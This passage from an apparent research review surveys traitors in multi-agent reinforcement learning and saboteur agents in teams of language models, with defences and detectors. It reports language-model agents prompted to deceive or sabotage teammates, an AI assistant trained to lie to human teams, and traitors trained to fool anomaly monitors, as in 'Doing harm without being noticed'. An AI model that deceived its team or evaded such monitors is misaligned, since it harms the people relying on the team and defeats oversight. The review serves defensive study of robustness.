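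Both games are two-player contests, so we can learn little about teams from these results. Kazari and Dán adapted the method for teams by giving the attacker control half of the time. Their version, generalised max-min training, is one of the three robust methods they compared.

### Attacks that last a few steps

The Wolfpack attack of Lee and colleagues first hits one randomly chosen unit and then the units most likely to help it. The attacker makes the first unit take the action that QMIX's mixing network estimates to be worst for the team. It then calculates how a learning step would adjust the other units' action values to make up for the damage, and picks the units whose action preferences would change most. For the next three steps, it makes those units take their worst actions too. Because the attacker has limited control, it uses a transformer to predict the coming states and starts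 when the damage is likely to be greatest.

On the 8m map, one such attack per game, lasting four steps, cut an ordinary QMIX team's win rate from 97.6% to 11.4%. The attacker controlled one Marine on the first step and three others on the next three steps, then none for the rest of the battle.

WALL, the matching defence, trains the team under these attacks. Across six StarCraft maps, WALL teams won 99.4% of games without an attack, compared with 98.7% for QMIX, so the defence did not reduce normal performance. Under the Wolfpack attack, they won 93.4%, compared with 39.4% for QMIX. They also did better than ROMANCE, a rival method, against an attack that hits one unit at a time, even though ROMANCE had trained against that attack. But the team learns less well if the training attack is too strong, as happened on the 8m map when the attacker hit four helpers instead of three.

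Withstanding a brief attack doesn't prepare a team for a permanent traitor. On 2s3z, ROMANCE won 79.8% of games against the brief attacks it was designed for. When Kazari and Dán gave it a traitor that spent the whole game trying to minimise the team's reward, ROMANCE won 5%. They call the comparison unfair because ROMANCE assumes a limited number of attacks. Neither group tested WALL against a permanent traitor.

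### Guessing who the traitor is

A team with a permanent traitor has time to work out who it is. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), some of whom had also designed Adversarial Minority Influence, used this to build a defence in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*. "Byzantine" is a term from research on computer networks for a component that may fail in any way, including the most harmful.

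In their model, each agent has a hidden type $\theta_i$, which is 0 if it is loyal and 1 if it is a traitor. Chance sets the types at the start of a game. Earlier methods choose a policy that does well on average over the possible types, each with its worst-case traitor:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta\Big].$$

Such a team has to find a single compromise that covers every possible traitor. Li and colleagues replace the prior probability $p(\theta)$ with $p(\theta \mid H)$, the probability given the history $H$ an agent has seen so far. An agent can then cooperate fully with teammates that have behaved well and stop relying on one that hasn't. The method, EIR-MAPPO, is named after the game-theoretic term *ex interim*, which refers to decisions players make once they know something about the situation.

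To calculate the exact odds that another agent is a traitor, an agent would need to know the other agents' policies. Each agent instead has a neural network that uses the agent's history to estimate who is a traitor. During training, the network can learn from the traitors' true identities, but in use it has only the agent's observations.

Li and colleagues prove that, given enough time, exact beliefs converge to the truth and the resulting policy does at least as well as the compromise. This guarantee is less useful in a StarCraft battle, where a team may lose before its beliefs converge.

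The StarCraft test of EIR-MAPPO pitted four Marines against three enemies, so a traitor left three loyal Marines to fight three enemies. Each finished team faced a new traitor trained against it. EIR-MAPPO earned close to the maximum reward of 20, about as much as a version that knew who the traitor was, and when there was no traitor it did as well as ordinary MAPPO. Trained teams of three nearly always beat three enemies on the standard map 3m, so most of the loss a traitor could cause in this test was avoidable.

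Recordings of the other teams show more examples of traitors misleading their teammates. In one, a traitor walked away from the battle and two Marines went with it, which left the last one to face three enemies. In another, a traitor stepped forward and two half-healthy Marines fell back, as they would if an ally were coming to relieve them. This left a badly wounded teammate exposed, and it died. The EIR-MAPPO team focused its fire on one enemy at a time and moved healthy Marines in front of wounded ones.

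EIR-MAPPO also resisted altered observations, which it had never met in training. To its teammates, a deceived unit is just another misbehaving one.

The method did much worse on 2s3z, where losing one unit leaves four against five. In Kazari and Dán's tests, an EIR-MAPPO team won only 20% of games against the traitor it had trained with.

### A scale of severity

Kazari and Dán point to two weaknesses in training against a worst-case traitor. First, a real traitor may have a goal other than maximum damage, such as staying unnoticed, and a broken robot has no goal. A team trained only against the worst case may not know how to respond to either. Second, the traitor used in training may not be the worst case, because its own training can get stuck on a mediocre strategy. The EIR-MAPPO team that won 20% of its games against its own traitor won only 7% to 12% against three of the traitors that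 Kazari and Dán trained with their own method.

That method is BATPAL, short for Bayesian Type-Partitioned Adversarial Learning. It exposes the team to traitors that do different amounts of damage. Kazari and Dán first train an ordinary team with policy $\pi_0$ as a fixed reference. The severity of a traitor with policy $\rho$ that controls member $v$ is then

$$\eta_\rho = \frac{V_{\max} - V(\pi_0, \rho)}{V_{\max} - V^{v}_{\min}}.$$

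$V_{\max}$ is the reference team's expected reward when everyone is loyal, and $V^v_{\min}$ is the lowest that a traitor replacing $v$ can make that reward. Severity is therefore 0 for a harmless member and 1 for the most harmful traitor possible. On 2s3z, $V_{\max}$ and $V^v_{\min}$ are set to 15.3 and 4, so a traitor that cuts the reference team's reward to 9.65 has a severity of 0.5.

Severity measures one team's total loss, including any loss a better team could have avoided. It can therefore be used to sort attackers, but not to assign fault.

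They divide the scale into $K$ equal bands, usually four, and train one attacker for each. The attacker for a band has to do as much damage as possible to the team in training, while its damage to the reference team stays within the band. It therefore plays two sets of games, one with each team, and minimises

$$V(\pi, \rho) - \lambda \log\big(V(\pi_0,\rho) - l\big) - \lambda \log\big(h - V(\pi_0,\rho)\big),$$

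where $l$ and $h$ are the lowest and highest rewards that the band allows the reference team. The logarithms act as walls, since the penalty grows without limit as the attacker nears either edge. If the attacker strays outside the band, the algorithm ignores the first term and pushes it back.

The bands are meant to produce attackers that behave differently. Kazari and Dán prove that two traitors with different effects on the reference team must differ in their actions by a minimum amount, but the guarantee is weak because it multiplies the squared difference in reward by $(1-\gamma)^2/2$, which is 0.00005 at the discount factor they used.

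Another of their results explains why bands might help with mild traitors. Suppose the team uses the policy with the best worst case for band $k$. If the agents can see the full state, its avoidable loss against any traitor in that band is at most

$$\frac{k}{K}\,\big(V_{\max} - V^v_{\min}\big).$$

The reference policy already loses no more than this amount against any traitor in the band. The best policy for the band must do at least as well in its worst case, and no policy can earn more than $V_{\max}$. With only one band, the limit is the range from $V_{\max}$ down to $V^v_{\min}$. With four bands on 2s3z, the limit is about 2.8 points of reward for the band with the mildest traitors and 11.3 for the band with the most severe.

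The team doesn't know which band it is facing, so each agent has a belief network like the one in EIR-MAPPO. The network uses the agent's own history to estimate which member, if any, is a traitor and which band the traitor is in. For a team of five with four bands, there are 21 possibilities, including that everyone is loyal. The agent's policy network receives the estimated probability of each, along with the agent's observations.

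In each round of training, the program draws one of the possibilities at random, plays a batch of games, and updates the attacker, the belief network and the team to minimise the avoidable loss averaged over all possibilities. Most training games contain a traitor, although real teams would rarely have one. Training on 2s3z took 2.8 times as long as with ordinary MAPPO, compared with 2.5 times for EIR-MAPPO.

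### How much of the loss was avoidable?

Kazari and Dán tested the finished teams against ten attackers. ACT is a traitor trained to minimise the team's reward, and no team had met it before. Two further versions of ACT also earned reward for behaving normally, which made them harder to spot. Other attackers came from the training of the rival methods, among them RAP, which trains a team against a group of worst-case traitors. For each attacker, Kazari and Dán also trained an informed defender, which knew the attacker's type and practised against it. These are some of the win rates on 2s3z:

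| Attacker | MAPPO | EIR-MAPPO | Generalised max-min | RAP | BATPAL | Informed defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96% | 98% | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| ACT | 0% | 35% | 22% | 20% | 72% | 75% |
| ACT, lightly disguised | 10% | 27% | 12% | 21% | 52% | 83% |
| ACT, heavily disguised | 38% | 56% | 57% | 74% | 71% | 90% |
| From EIR-MAPPO's training | 0% | 20% | 4% | 17% | 38% | 65% |
| From generalised max-min training | 8% | 15% | 64% | 47% | 50% | 69% |
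| From RAP's training | 0% | 19% | 1% | 58% | 51% | 64% |

ACT cut the ordinary MAPPO team's win rate from 96% to zero. The informed defender won 75% of its games against the same traitor, so, allowing for chance variation in the games, at least 75 of the 96 points lost were avoidable. The avoidable loss could be larger, since a best response might win more often than the informed defender.

This changes the picture of the early attacks on 2s3z, where the loss of one unit in five seemed enough to explain the defeats. Four loyal units can beat five enemies in three games out of four if they have trained for it. (This is an average over all five units as the traitor, and losing a Stalker may be harder to make up for than losing a Zealot.)

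BATPAL recovered 72 of the 75 points without information about what it was facing. The remaining 3-point gap could be due to chance, given 50 games for each of the five possible traitors.

The same calculation works for the other three tasks, with scores out of 100. The two that are not StarCraft maps use scaled rewards instead of win rates.

| Task | MAPPO, no attack | MAPPO against ACT | Best defence tested | Avoidable share of the loss |
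|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 96 | 0 | 75 | at least 78% |
| StarCraft, MMM | 100 | 46 | 89 | at least 80% |
| Covering landmarks | 99 | 53 | 83 | at least 65% |
| Foraging | 97 | 24 | 50 | at least 36% |

On MMM, the best defence, BATPAL, won 89% of games and the informed defender won 87%, so the informed defender's win rate is not an upper limit. In foraging, nearly two thirds of the loss may have been unavoidable, or the defenders may have been further from the best response than they were on MMM.

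The high share on 2s3z may also be partly due to the map, because a team that can win from memory learns little about reacting to its teammates.

### Where the defence is weak

Each attacker appears to be one fixed policy that played every team. A harder test would train a new ACT against the finished BATPAL team, as Li and colleagues did for EIR-MAPPO. BATPAL's 72% may not hold in such a test, since a repeated attack beat Gleave and colleagues' retrained runners.

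BATPAL struggled even against existing attackers. It won 38% of games against the traitor from EIR-MAPPO's training, 27 points less than the informed defender. On 11m, where each side has eleven Marines, it won 29%, while EIR-MAPPO itself won 51%. Ten Marines without a traitor nearly always beat eleven, so a much higher win rate was probably possible.

Kazari and Dán write that BATPAL almost always beats the rival methods against the attackers those methods trained with, but in their main results it did so in only seven of twelve cases, across four tasks and three rivals. BATPAL's advantage is that it does well against many attackers, while a team trained against one attacker may do better against that attacker but very badly against others. For example, the generalised max-min team won 64% of the time against its own traitor and 1% against RAP's.

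BATPAL had the most trouble with mild traitors. On 2s3z, it won 66% and 55% against its own attackers from the two mildest bands, while informed defenders won 96% and 94%. In the most severe band it won 70%, only 3 points less than the informed defender. The theory puts the smallest limit on avoidable loss in the mildest band, but it assumes a separate policy for each band and agents that see the full state. A real team first has to recognise the traitor, and a traitor that does little damage probably looks much like a loyal member.

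Without the belief network, the win rate against ACT fell from 72% to 33%. When Kazari and Dán replaced the network's estimates with the correct labels, the win rate was still only 34%. They explain that the label gives the severity of an attack, not the traitor's behaviour. A team that always gets the right label in training can learn one fixed reply to each label, which may be wrong for a new traitor with the same severity, whereas a team with uncertain beliefs has to learn to hedge.

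The results also depend heavily on the number of bands. Against ACT on 2s3z, BATPAL's win rate was 16% with three bands, 72% with four and 79% with five. A slightly finer scale does not easily explain the jump from three bands to four, and it is unclear how well the method would work on a new task without tuning.

Several traitors are even harder to withstand. Kazari and Dán trained a team of ten on MMM to expect three traitors, with one attacker controlling all three. The team won 32% of its games against two ACT traitors and none against three. Training has to cover all 120 ways to pick three traitors from a team of ten.

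### Teammates that watch each other

BATPAL does not alert the operator when a team member is a traitor. Separate research has produced detectors for operators who want to know, so that they can repair or replace the machine. In *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kazari, Shereen and Dán had teammates predict each other's actions and raise an alarm when the predictions were wrong too often.

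After the team has finished training, each agent $i$ gets a network for every teammate $j$. Over 20,000 normal games, the network learns to predict the probability $p^{ij}_t(a)$ that $j$ will take action $a$ at step $t$, using only what $i$ observes. A team of five needs 20 such networks, and a team of ten needs 90. The normality score is the average of

$$z_t = \log \frac{p^{ij}_t(a^j_t)}{\max_a p^{ij}_t(a)}$$

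over a window of recent steps, where $a^j_t$ is the action that $j$ actually took. Agent $i$ treats $j$ as compromised when the average drops below a threshold.

The score is zero if the teammate takes its most likely action. Suppose the network gives "attack" a probability of 60%. A teammate that takes an action with a probability of 30% scores −0.7, and one that takes an action with a probability of 0.6% scores −4.6. Dividing by the highest probability avoids penalizing a teammate for being hard to predict. For example, if all five actions have a probability of 20%, each scores zero.

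Researchers usually measure a detector's accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked game as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 1 on both 2s3z and MMM against an attacker that controlled one unit's actions to minimise the team's reward, and 0.999 against Lin and colleagues' attack on observations. In foraging, it was 0.979 against the first attack and 0.873 against the second.

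Detection was also fast. On MMM, where a game can last 150 steps, it took fewer than 10 steps on average, with almost no false alarms. It took up to about 20 steps when the attack began partway through the game. Detection was slower, relative to the length of the game, in a pursuit task with only five actions, where almost any action is plausible in the first few steps.

When traitors are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it seldom flags a normal game. If a traitor appears in one game out of a thousand and the detector wrongly flags 1% of normal games, it will raise about ten false alarms for each real one.

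The 2023 detector needs a list of separate actions, which a robot that sets the force of each motor doesn't have. In *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the same three researchers predict a bell-shaped distribution over continuous actions, with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The score becomes

$$z_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(a_t-\mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} (a_t-\mu_t).$$

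If the prediction is right and the action has $d$ dimensions, this score has a mean of $-d/2$ and a variance of $d/2$ in every situation. Detection then becomes a search for a lasting shift in the mean, for which engineers have long used a running total called CUSUM:

$$c_t = \max\Big\{0,\; c_{t-1} + \frac{-d/2 - z_t}{\sqrt{d/2}} - w\Big\}.$$

Each step adds the surprise minus an allowance $w$ to the total, which can't fall below zero, so a traitor's long record of good behaviour can't offset its later bad behaviour. In a task with four-dimensional actions and $w = 0.5$, a teammate that kept scoring −5 instead of the normal −2 would add about 1.6 at each step until the total crossed the threshold. A second total tracks deviations in the opposite direction, to catch a teammate that follows the prediction more closely than a loyal one would.

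In four tasks, the detector's AUC against the most harmful attacker was between 0.993 and 0.999. It stayed above 0.99 in the two tasks where Kazari and colleagues tested two traitors at once and required the detector to find both.

### Doing harm without being noticed

A traitor that knows about the detector can try to avoid it. Kazari and colleagues trained such traitors by adding the normality scores to their reward:

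$$r_t = -R_t + \sum_i \lambda_i z^i_t.$$

Higher weights $\lambda_i$ make the traitor behave more as its teammates expect. In StarCraft and the pursuit task, traitors that were harder to detect did less damage, because they had to do much of a loyal member's work to look loyal. The exception was foraging, where one traitor did as much damage as the most harmful attacker and was caught in only about 20% of games.

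Kazari and colleagues suggest two reasons. Agents that observe different things can't predict each other well. And in a task that needs very precise cooperation, a slight change in one member's behaviour can ruin the result. For example, a robot might let go of a box a second early.

Some attacks in the 2025 paper did considerable damage and were still hard to detect, although the paper concludes that only attacks with very limited impact can escape notice. In a task called World Comm, a traitor that acted at random cut the team's reward from 37.6 to 30.4, two thirds of the damage done by the most harmful attacker, yet the AUC for detecting it was only 0.677. In Multiwalker, small changes to one robot's normal actions did about a third of the maximum damage, with an AUC of 0.674. The most harmful attacks were easy to detect in every task.

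All of this assumes that teammates can see what the traitor does. The 2025 paper requires every agent to have at least one teammate that can always observe its actions. In StarCraft, units have limited sight, and traitors often left the team and hid.

### After the alarm

Both detection papers propose that a team could remove the traitor, replace it, or adjust the loyal members' policies, but neither paper tests any of these responses.

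Simply removing a traitor may not help a team much. Most of the StarCraft teams that Lee, Kang and colleagues tested did much worse with one or two units missing. A traitor that only withholds its help does about as much harm as a missing teammate, so removing it makes little difference. Removal helps more when the traitor misleads its teammates or gets in their way.

Replacing the traitor works if the team has a spare, like the third robot in the warehouse. Otherwise the loyal members need a policy for playing without the traitor's help. The informed defender's 75% on 2s3z suggests what such a policy could achieve, but that defender was prepared from the first step. A team that switches policies after an alarm has already relied on the traitor for several steps and may be out of position.

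BATPAL and EIR-MAPPO avoid the abrupt switch. An agent's behaviour can change gradually as its suspicion grows, and change back if the suspicion was wrong. Their belief networks were also trained on games with traitors, while the detectors were trained only on normal games. Because a traitor changes the situation for everyone, a loyal Marine whose formation has collapsed may act in ways its teammates never saw in training, and a detector could flag it too. The tests measured how reliably the detectors flagged the actual traitor and how often they raised alarms in normal games, but not how often they flagged loyal members during an attack.

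A traitor could also falsely accuse a loyal teammate. In the tests, an alarm from any single loyal member was enough, but a real team doesn't know which of its members are loyal. If one alarm is enough to expel a teammate, a traitor can expel the others one by one. Kazari and colleagues mention a rule that requires alarms from several members, which would stop a lone traitor from doing this. But the rule would slow detection, and it can't protect a robot that has only one neighbour to watch it, such as one at the end of a row.

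## Does one bad member also damage a team of language-model agents?

One bad member lowers the results of most teams of language-model agents, but the loss ranges from almost nothing to more than half the score. Much of the difference seems to come from whether another member can check or redo the bad member's work. Many agent teams now in use consist of language models that exchange text. Each model has written instructions, called a prompt, that give it a role such as programmer or tester. The members are often copies of one model, and usually nobody has trained them to work together. Researchers mostly create a bad member just by changing its prompt.

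### Chains, open groups and hierarchies

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares six systems, each with one of three structures. In a chain, each member passes its work to the next. In an open group, all members talk to one another. In a hierarchy, one member directs or judges the others, who may also talk among themselves. The teams had two to five members and worked on programming, arithmetic puzzles with hidden traps, translation, and judging which of two chatbot answers was better.

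One member of each team was faulty, usually the one that did the main work. The researchers either rewrote its instructions so that it would make errors that were hard to notice, or inserted errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences in each of its messages. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Structure and model | No faulty member | Rewritten instructions | Inserted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
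| Chain, GPT-3.5 | 55.6 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Open group, GPT-3.5 | 54.4 | 43.9 | 40.3 |
| Hierarchy, GPT-3.5 | 53.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 |
| Chain, GPT-4o | 67.2 | 30.1 | 44.1 |
| Open group, GPT-4o | 67.5 | 56.9 | 60.5 |
| Hierarchy, GPT-4o | 67.8 | 60.8 | 64.0 |

The chains lost 23.7 points on average, the open groups 10.5 and the hierarchies 5.5.

Much of the worst loss was avoidable. With a saboteur, the GPT-4o chain lost 37 points and scored 30.1. A single honest copy of GPT-4o working alone scored 60.5, so the chain's honest members could have avoided about 30 points of the loss by letting one of them do the whole job. The hierarchies with a faulty member did about as well as a single honest agent, or slightly better.

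The ranking of structures is less certain than the averages suggest, because there were only two systems of each kind and two of the six only write code. On programming, the only task all six did, inserted errors lowered the scores of the GPT-3.5 chains by 23 and 35 points, the open groups by 33 and 30, and the hierarchies by 9 and 23. The chains did no worse on average than the open groups, and one hierarchy lost as much as one chain.

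One system stood out, a debate in which two members answer the same problem and a third chooses between their answers. When the researchers put errors into 60% of the lines, the debate's score fell from 62 to 47, while the score of a five-member chain called MetaGPT fell from 50 to 7. Huang and colleagues attribute the strength of hierarchies to a top member that sees several versions of the answer. If they are right, having a second answer matters more than having a member in charge, and a hierarchy that produces only one answer may be no safer than a chain.

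Hierarchies also lost the least when the researchers used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. With rewritten instructions, hierarchies lost 9 points, compared with 38 for open groups and 62 for chains. With inserted errors, open groups lost slightly more than chains.

### Losing a vote or losing an argument

In a chain of agents, a faulty programmer agent can ruin the result without influencing any other agent, much as a traitor in StarCraft can hurt its team by hiding. To tell whether a bad member also misleads the others, we need to know what they would have answered without it.

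*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one bad member damages a team of language-model agents. Three copies of a model answered a question separately, then read one another's answers and reasons and revised their own twice. The majority decided the team's answer. One member was an adversary told to argue for a wrong answer. The teams' accuracy fell by 10% to almost 40% compared with debates among honest members.

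Some of that loss would occur even if the adversary convinced nobody. If each of three honest members is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

If one member of a three-agent team always votes for a wrong answer, the team loses that member's correct votes, and both of the others have to be right for the majority to be right. If each is right independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.8$, the team's accuracy drops from 89.6% to 64%.

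The honest members' own accuracy shows the rest. Their first answers came before they had read anything from the adversary.

| Model and test | Honest members, first answer | Honest members, last answer | Team's vote, first | Team's vote, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, general knowledge | 61.6% | 33.5% | 55.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3.5, common misconceptions | 55.5% | 28.3% | 47.2% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, general knowledge | 54.6% | 27.4% | 44.2% | 18.8% |
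| GPT-4o, general knowledge | 85.0% | 83.5% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o, common misconceptions | 66.6% | 65.3% | 57.4% | 60.0% |

With GPT-3.5, the adversary talked the others out of correct answers, and their agreement with it nearly doubled on the general-knowledge test. This is clearer evidence that an adversary misled its teammates than most of the StarCraft recordings provide. With GPT-4o, the honest members mostly kept their answers, so the team lost little more than the adversary's own vote.

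Further rounds of debate did not help, because members that had switched to the wrong answer rarely switched back. Larger teams scored higher overall, but their accuracy still fell from round to round. A warning that some members might be trying to mislead the others helped most models.

Other open discussions have resisted a bad member much better. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a shipwreck or a crash on the moon. Giving one member the worst possible ranking and telling it to sabotage the team barely changed the results. The researchers suggest that members tended to compromise, which diluted good advice as well as bad. The teams did worse than their best member even when they knew who that was. The sabotage test is weak evidence because it used only three runs per condition on two small,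 old models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. A ranking also allows compromises that a multiple-choice question does not.

A saboteur can also prevent a team from reaching a decision. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of Qwen3-14B models to agree on a number, with nothing at stake in which number they chose. Groups without a saboteur succeeded in only 67.4% of runs. Adding one disruptive member to eight honest ones made success much rarer. The group usually ran out of time and hardly ever settled on an invalid number. The honest members' instructions may have contributed to this, because under one rule all agents, not just the honest ones, had to propose the same value to win, so a single holdout could keep the others waiting.

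### When nobody can check the work

A hierarchy offers little protection if the member at the top has to rely on what the others tell it. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested a team of seven models. Six of them, in two layers, wrote arguments about a multiple-choice question on a long text, and the seventh chose the answer from the arguments without seeing the text. The team was right 92.8% of the time when all members were honest, but only 44.3% of the time when one member of the second layer argued against the right answer. The final model scored 37.9% with neither the text nor any arguments, so one dishonest member removed nearly all the benefit of the team.

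That was the most severe case they found, and each of the six models had seen only part of the text. In a second test, the final model received ordinary questions that it could also answer alone. One deceptive member then cut the team's win rate against a reference model from 49.2% to 37.9%. This loss was smaller, but it was enough to cancel the team's gain over a single model. Wolf and colleagues report that defences that need no labelled examples of deception recovered most of the lost performance.

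Errors that a team could catch still get through if nobody checks for them. One chain that Huang and colleagues tested has an analyst, a programmer and a tester, and runs its code through a compiler. Syntax errors barely affected it, lowering its score from 76.2 to 75.6. Errors in what the code did lowered the score to 40.9, because the code still ran. The members also accepted faulty code more readily when it came with a false claim that someone had fixed the problem.

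The researchers then added two safeguards to this chain. They told every member to challenge work that looked wrong, and they added an inspector that read and corrected every message. Together these raised the score from 43.3 to 75.0 against the member with rewritten instructions, and from 40.9 to 73.8 against inserted errors. The safeguards did no harm when all members were honest. However, a faulty inspector could do a great deal of damage, because it sees and rewrites every message.

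No defence for a StarCraft team has recovered this much of the loss from a permanent traitor on 2s3z, probably because a loyal unit cannot use a traitor's weapons, whereas a language model can usually redo another agent's work. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports an extreme case in which networks of seven agents kept consensus on school-level maths problems with up to six malicious members. With six malicious members, though, "consensus" may mean little more than that the one honest agent kept its own correct answer.

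### One bad cook among four

The closest match to the StarCraft experiments is a version of *Overcooked* for four players. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) used language models that chat while they cook, so the team cannot stop to inspect each step. One cook had hidden instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time, in one of three ways. Without a bad cook, a team of GPT-5.4 mini models served an average of 7.4 soups per game. The average fell to 6.0 when the bad cook promised to do one job and did another, to 6.3 when it took over its teammates' jobs, and to 4.7 when it left half-prepared ingredients on out-of-the-way tables.

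The cook that lied about its plans therefore did less damage than the one that misplaced ingredients. The lie was easy to check against what the cook did next, and in nearly half of the corrective messages the speaker took over the neglected work itself. Misplaced ingredients caused trouble several steps later, when the reason was hard to see. (There was no test with only three cooks, so we can't tell how much of any loss came from missing labour.)

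The other cooks directed a correction at the culprit in 97% of games with misplaced ingredients, but they also described what had gone wrong in any such message in only 31%. For the cook that broke its promises, the figures were 90% and 61%, and the team recovered better. Heo and colleagues conclude that a team recovers when one message contains both the culprit's name and a description of the problem. This is plausible, but misplaced ingredients may also be harder to make up for than broken promises. The 97% also overstates how often the cooks suspected the culprit, because a plain request to the bad cook to bring tomatoes could count as a correction.

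Telling the cooks to work out who was causing a problem cut output from 8.0 soups to 5.0 when no bad cook was present, as they interrupted one another over ordinary delays. When ingredients were misplaced, the same instruction raised output from 2.7 to 4.8. That gain is doubtful, because the paper elsewhere reports 4.7 soups for the same team under what appears to be the same ordinary prompt. There is better evidence that suspicion harms honest teams. Berdoz and colleagues found that honest groups agreed in 75.4% of runs when their instructions did not mention possible saboteurs, and in 59.1% when they did. Robust training similarly reduced performance in the foraging game.

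### Better models make better saboteurs

Most of this evidence comes from models several generations old, and it is mixed on whether newer models resist a bad member better. GPT-4o resisted false arguments far better than GPT-3.5. But a chain of GPT-4o agents lost 37 points when one member had rewritten instructions, while a chain of GPT-3.5 agents lost 17. Huang and colleagues explain that GPT-3.5 often lost track of its instructions to make errors and corrected its work when other agents asked, whereas GPT-4o followed the instructions faithfully.

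The newest models in these experiments, from early 2026, were still vulnerable. Teams of the full GPT-5.4 model lost 38% of their soups to misplaced ingredients, compared with 36% for the mini version and 54% for the smallest one. Teams of Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 lost 41% and 42%. None of the experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better at both detecting sabotage and carrying it out.

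### Attackers that needed no training

Gleave and colleagues trained each humanoid attacker against one victim. Nearly all the bad members described here needed only new instructions, and the same instructions worked on models from several companies. This makes the attack much easier to carry out. But the measured damage is probably well below the worst case, because nobody searched for the behaviour that would hurt a given team most.

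When Amayuelas and colleagues had the adversary write several arguments and use the most persuasive, the teams' accuracy on common misconceptions fell by about another 7%. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) describes an attacker that has access to only one member of a team and prepares misleading text by simulating that member's discussions with others. This resembles the use of a substitute policy in StarCraft.

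The attacker closest to a trained adversarial policy has so far been tested on teams of people. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) added an AI assistant to 25 teams of three students, who answered trivia questions and divided points according to whom they trusted. The assistant used reinforcement learning and a model of how trust rises and falls to decide when to answer correctly and when to lie, and it lowered the teams' scores. Language models only divided the points in replays of the recorded games, so their choices could not affect what the assistant did next.

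## How is an attacker trained when the victim's loss is not its own gain?

A language model can be told in plain words to make its team fail. In reinforcement learning, that goal has to be expressed as a number, which is easy to choose only in a zero-sum game, where the attacker can maximise its own reward. In a general-sum game, an attacker that maximises its own reward may leave the victim unharmed. For example, a driver rewarded for getting home quickly has no reason to bother the car behind.

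### Draws and bonuses

Gleave and colleagues trained their humanoid attackers on the attackers' own reward. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) object that few games are exactly zero-sum. (This is not the Guo group that put a traitor among eleven Marines.) Designers often give both sides the same score for a draw, and they often add small rewards during play, such as for moving well, to help agents learn.

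In one version of simulated sumo, the winner earns 1,000 points, the loser loses 1,000, and a draw costs both players 1,000. An attacker's score for each result then depends on its objective:

| Result for the attacker | Its own reward | Negative of the victim's reward | Its own reward minus the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Draw | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Loss | −1,000 | −1,000 | −2,000 |

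An attacker trained to maximize its own reward minus the victim's prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a defeat. If it counted only its own reward, it would gain nothing by turning a defeat into a draw, even though the victim would score 2,000 points fewer, and if it counted only the victim's reward, it would have no reason to turn a draw into a win.

Bonuses cause more trouble in the full game of StarCraft II, which Guo and colleagues used instead of the skirmishes of SMAC. There, players gather resources and build armies. A win earns 1 point and a defeat loses 1, but players also earn reward for killing enemies and collecting resources. An attacker can therefore raise its own reward by mining in its own corner of the map, without lowering the victim's reward.

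### Maximising the difference

The remedy that Guo and colleagues propose is to train the attacker on the difference between the two players' expected future rewards:

$$\max_\theta \; \big[V^\alpha(s) - V^\nu(s)\big].$$

$V^\alpha(s)$ is the attacker's expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards, $V^\nu(s)$ is the victim's, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the attacker's policy. Because the victim's policy is frozen, both values depend only on the attacker's policy.

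The attacker cannot see what the victim sees, but it can train a second network to predict the victim's future reward from the attacker's own observations. It does need to know the victim's reward at each step. Guo and colleagues consider this reasonable because a player can usually work out the opponent's reward from the result and from statistics such as the number of units killed.

The two networks estimate an advantage for each player. $A^\alpha_t$ is how much more reward the attacker can expect if it takes this action rather than playing as usual, and $A^\nu_t$ is how much more the victim can expect. The attacker's action is scored by the difference, $A^\alpha_t - A^\nu_t$, so an action that gains the attacker 1 point and loses the victim 2 scores 3, while one that gains both players 2 scores 0.

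Training then follows PPO. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of the chosen action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The attacker maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\text{clip}(\rho_t)\,A^\alpha_t,\; \rho_t A^\alpha_t\big) - \min\big(\text{clip}(\rho_t)\,A^\nu_t,\; \rho_t A^\nu_t\big),$$

where $\text{clip}(\rho_t)$ keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and an action that is good for the attacker, the first half stops growing once the action has become 20% more likely. The policy then has no reason to move further on the strength of one batch of games.

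As printed, the second half does not impose this cap. If an action lowers the victim's score by 1 point and has become 50% more likely, the second half adds 1.5 to the total, whereas a cap would limit the addition to 1.2. Replacing the second minimum with a maximum would restore the cap. The attacks worked anyway, perhaps because small learning steps keep the ratio close to 1.

There is also a simpler route to the same goal. In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) show that the difference between the two values equals the value of a single combined reward:

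$$V^\alpha - V^\nu = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r^\alpha_t - r^\nu_t\big)\Big].$$

An attacker can therefore subtract the victim's reward from its own at every step and run any standard algorithm on the result.

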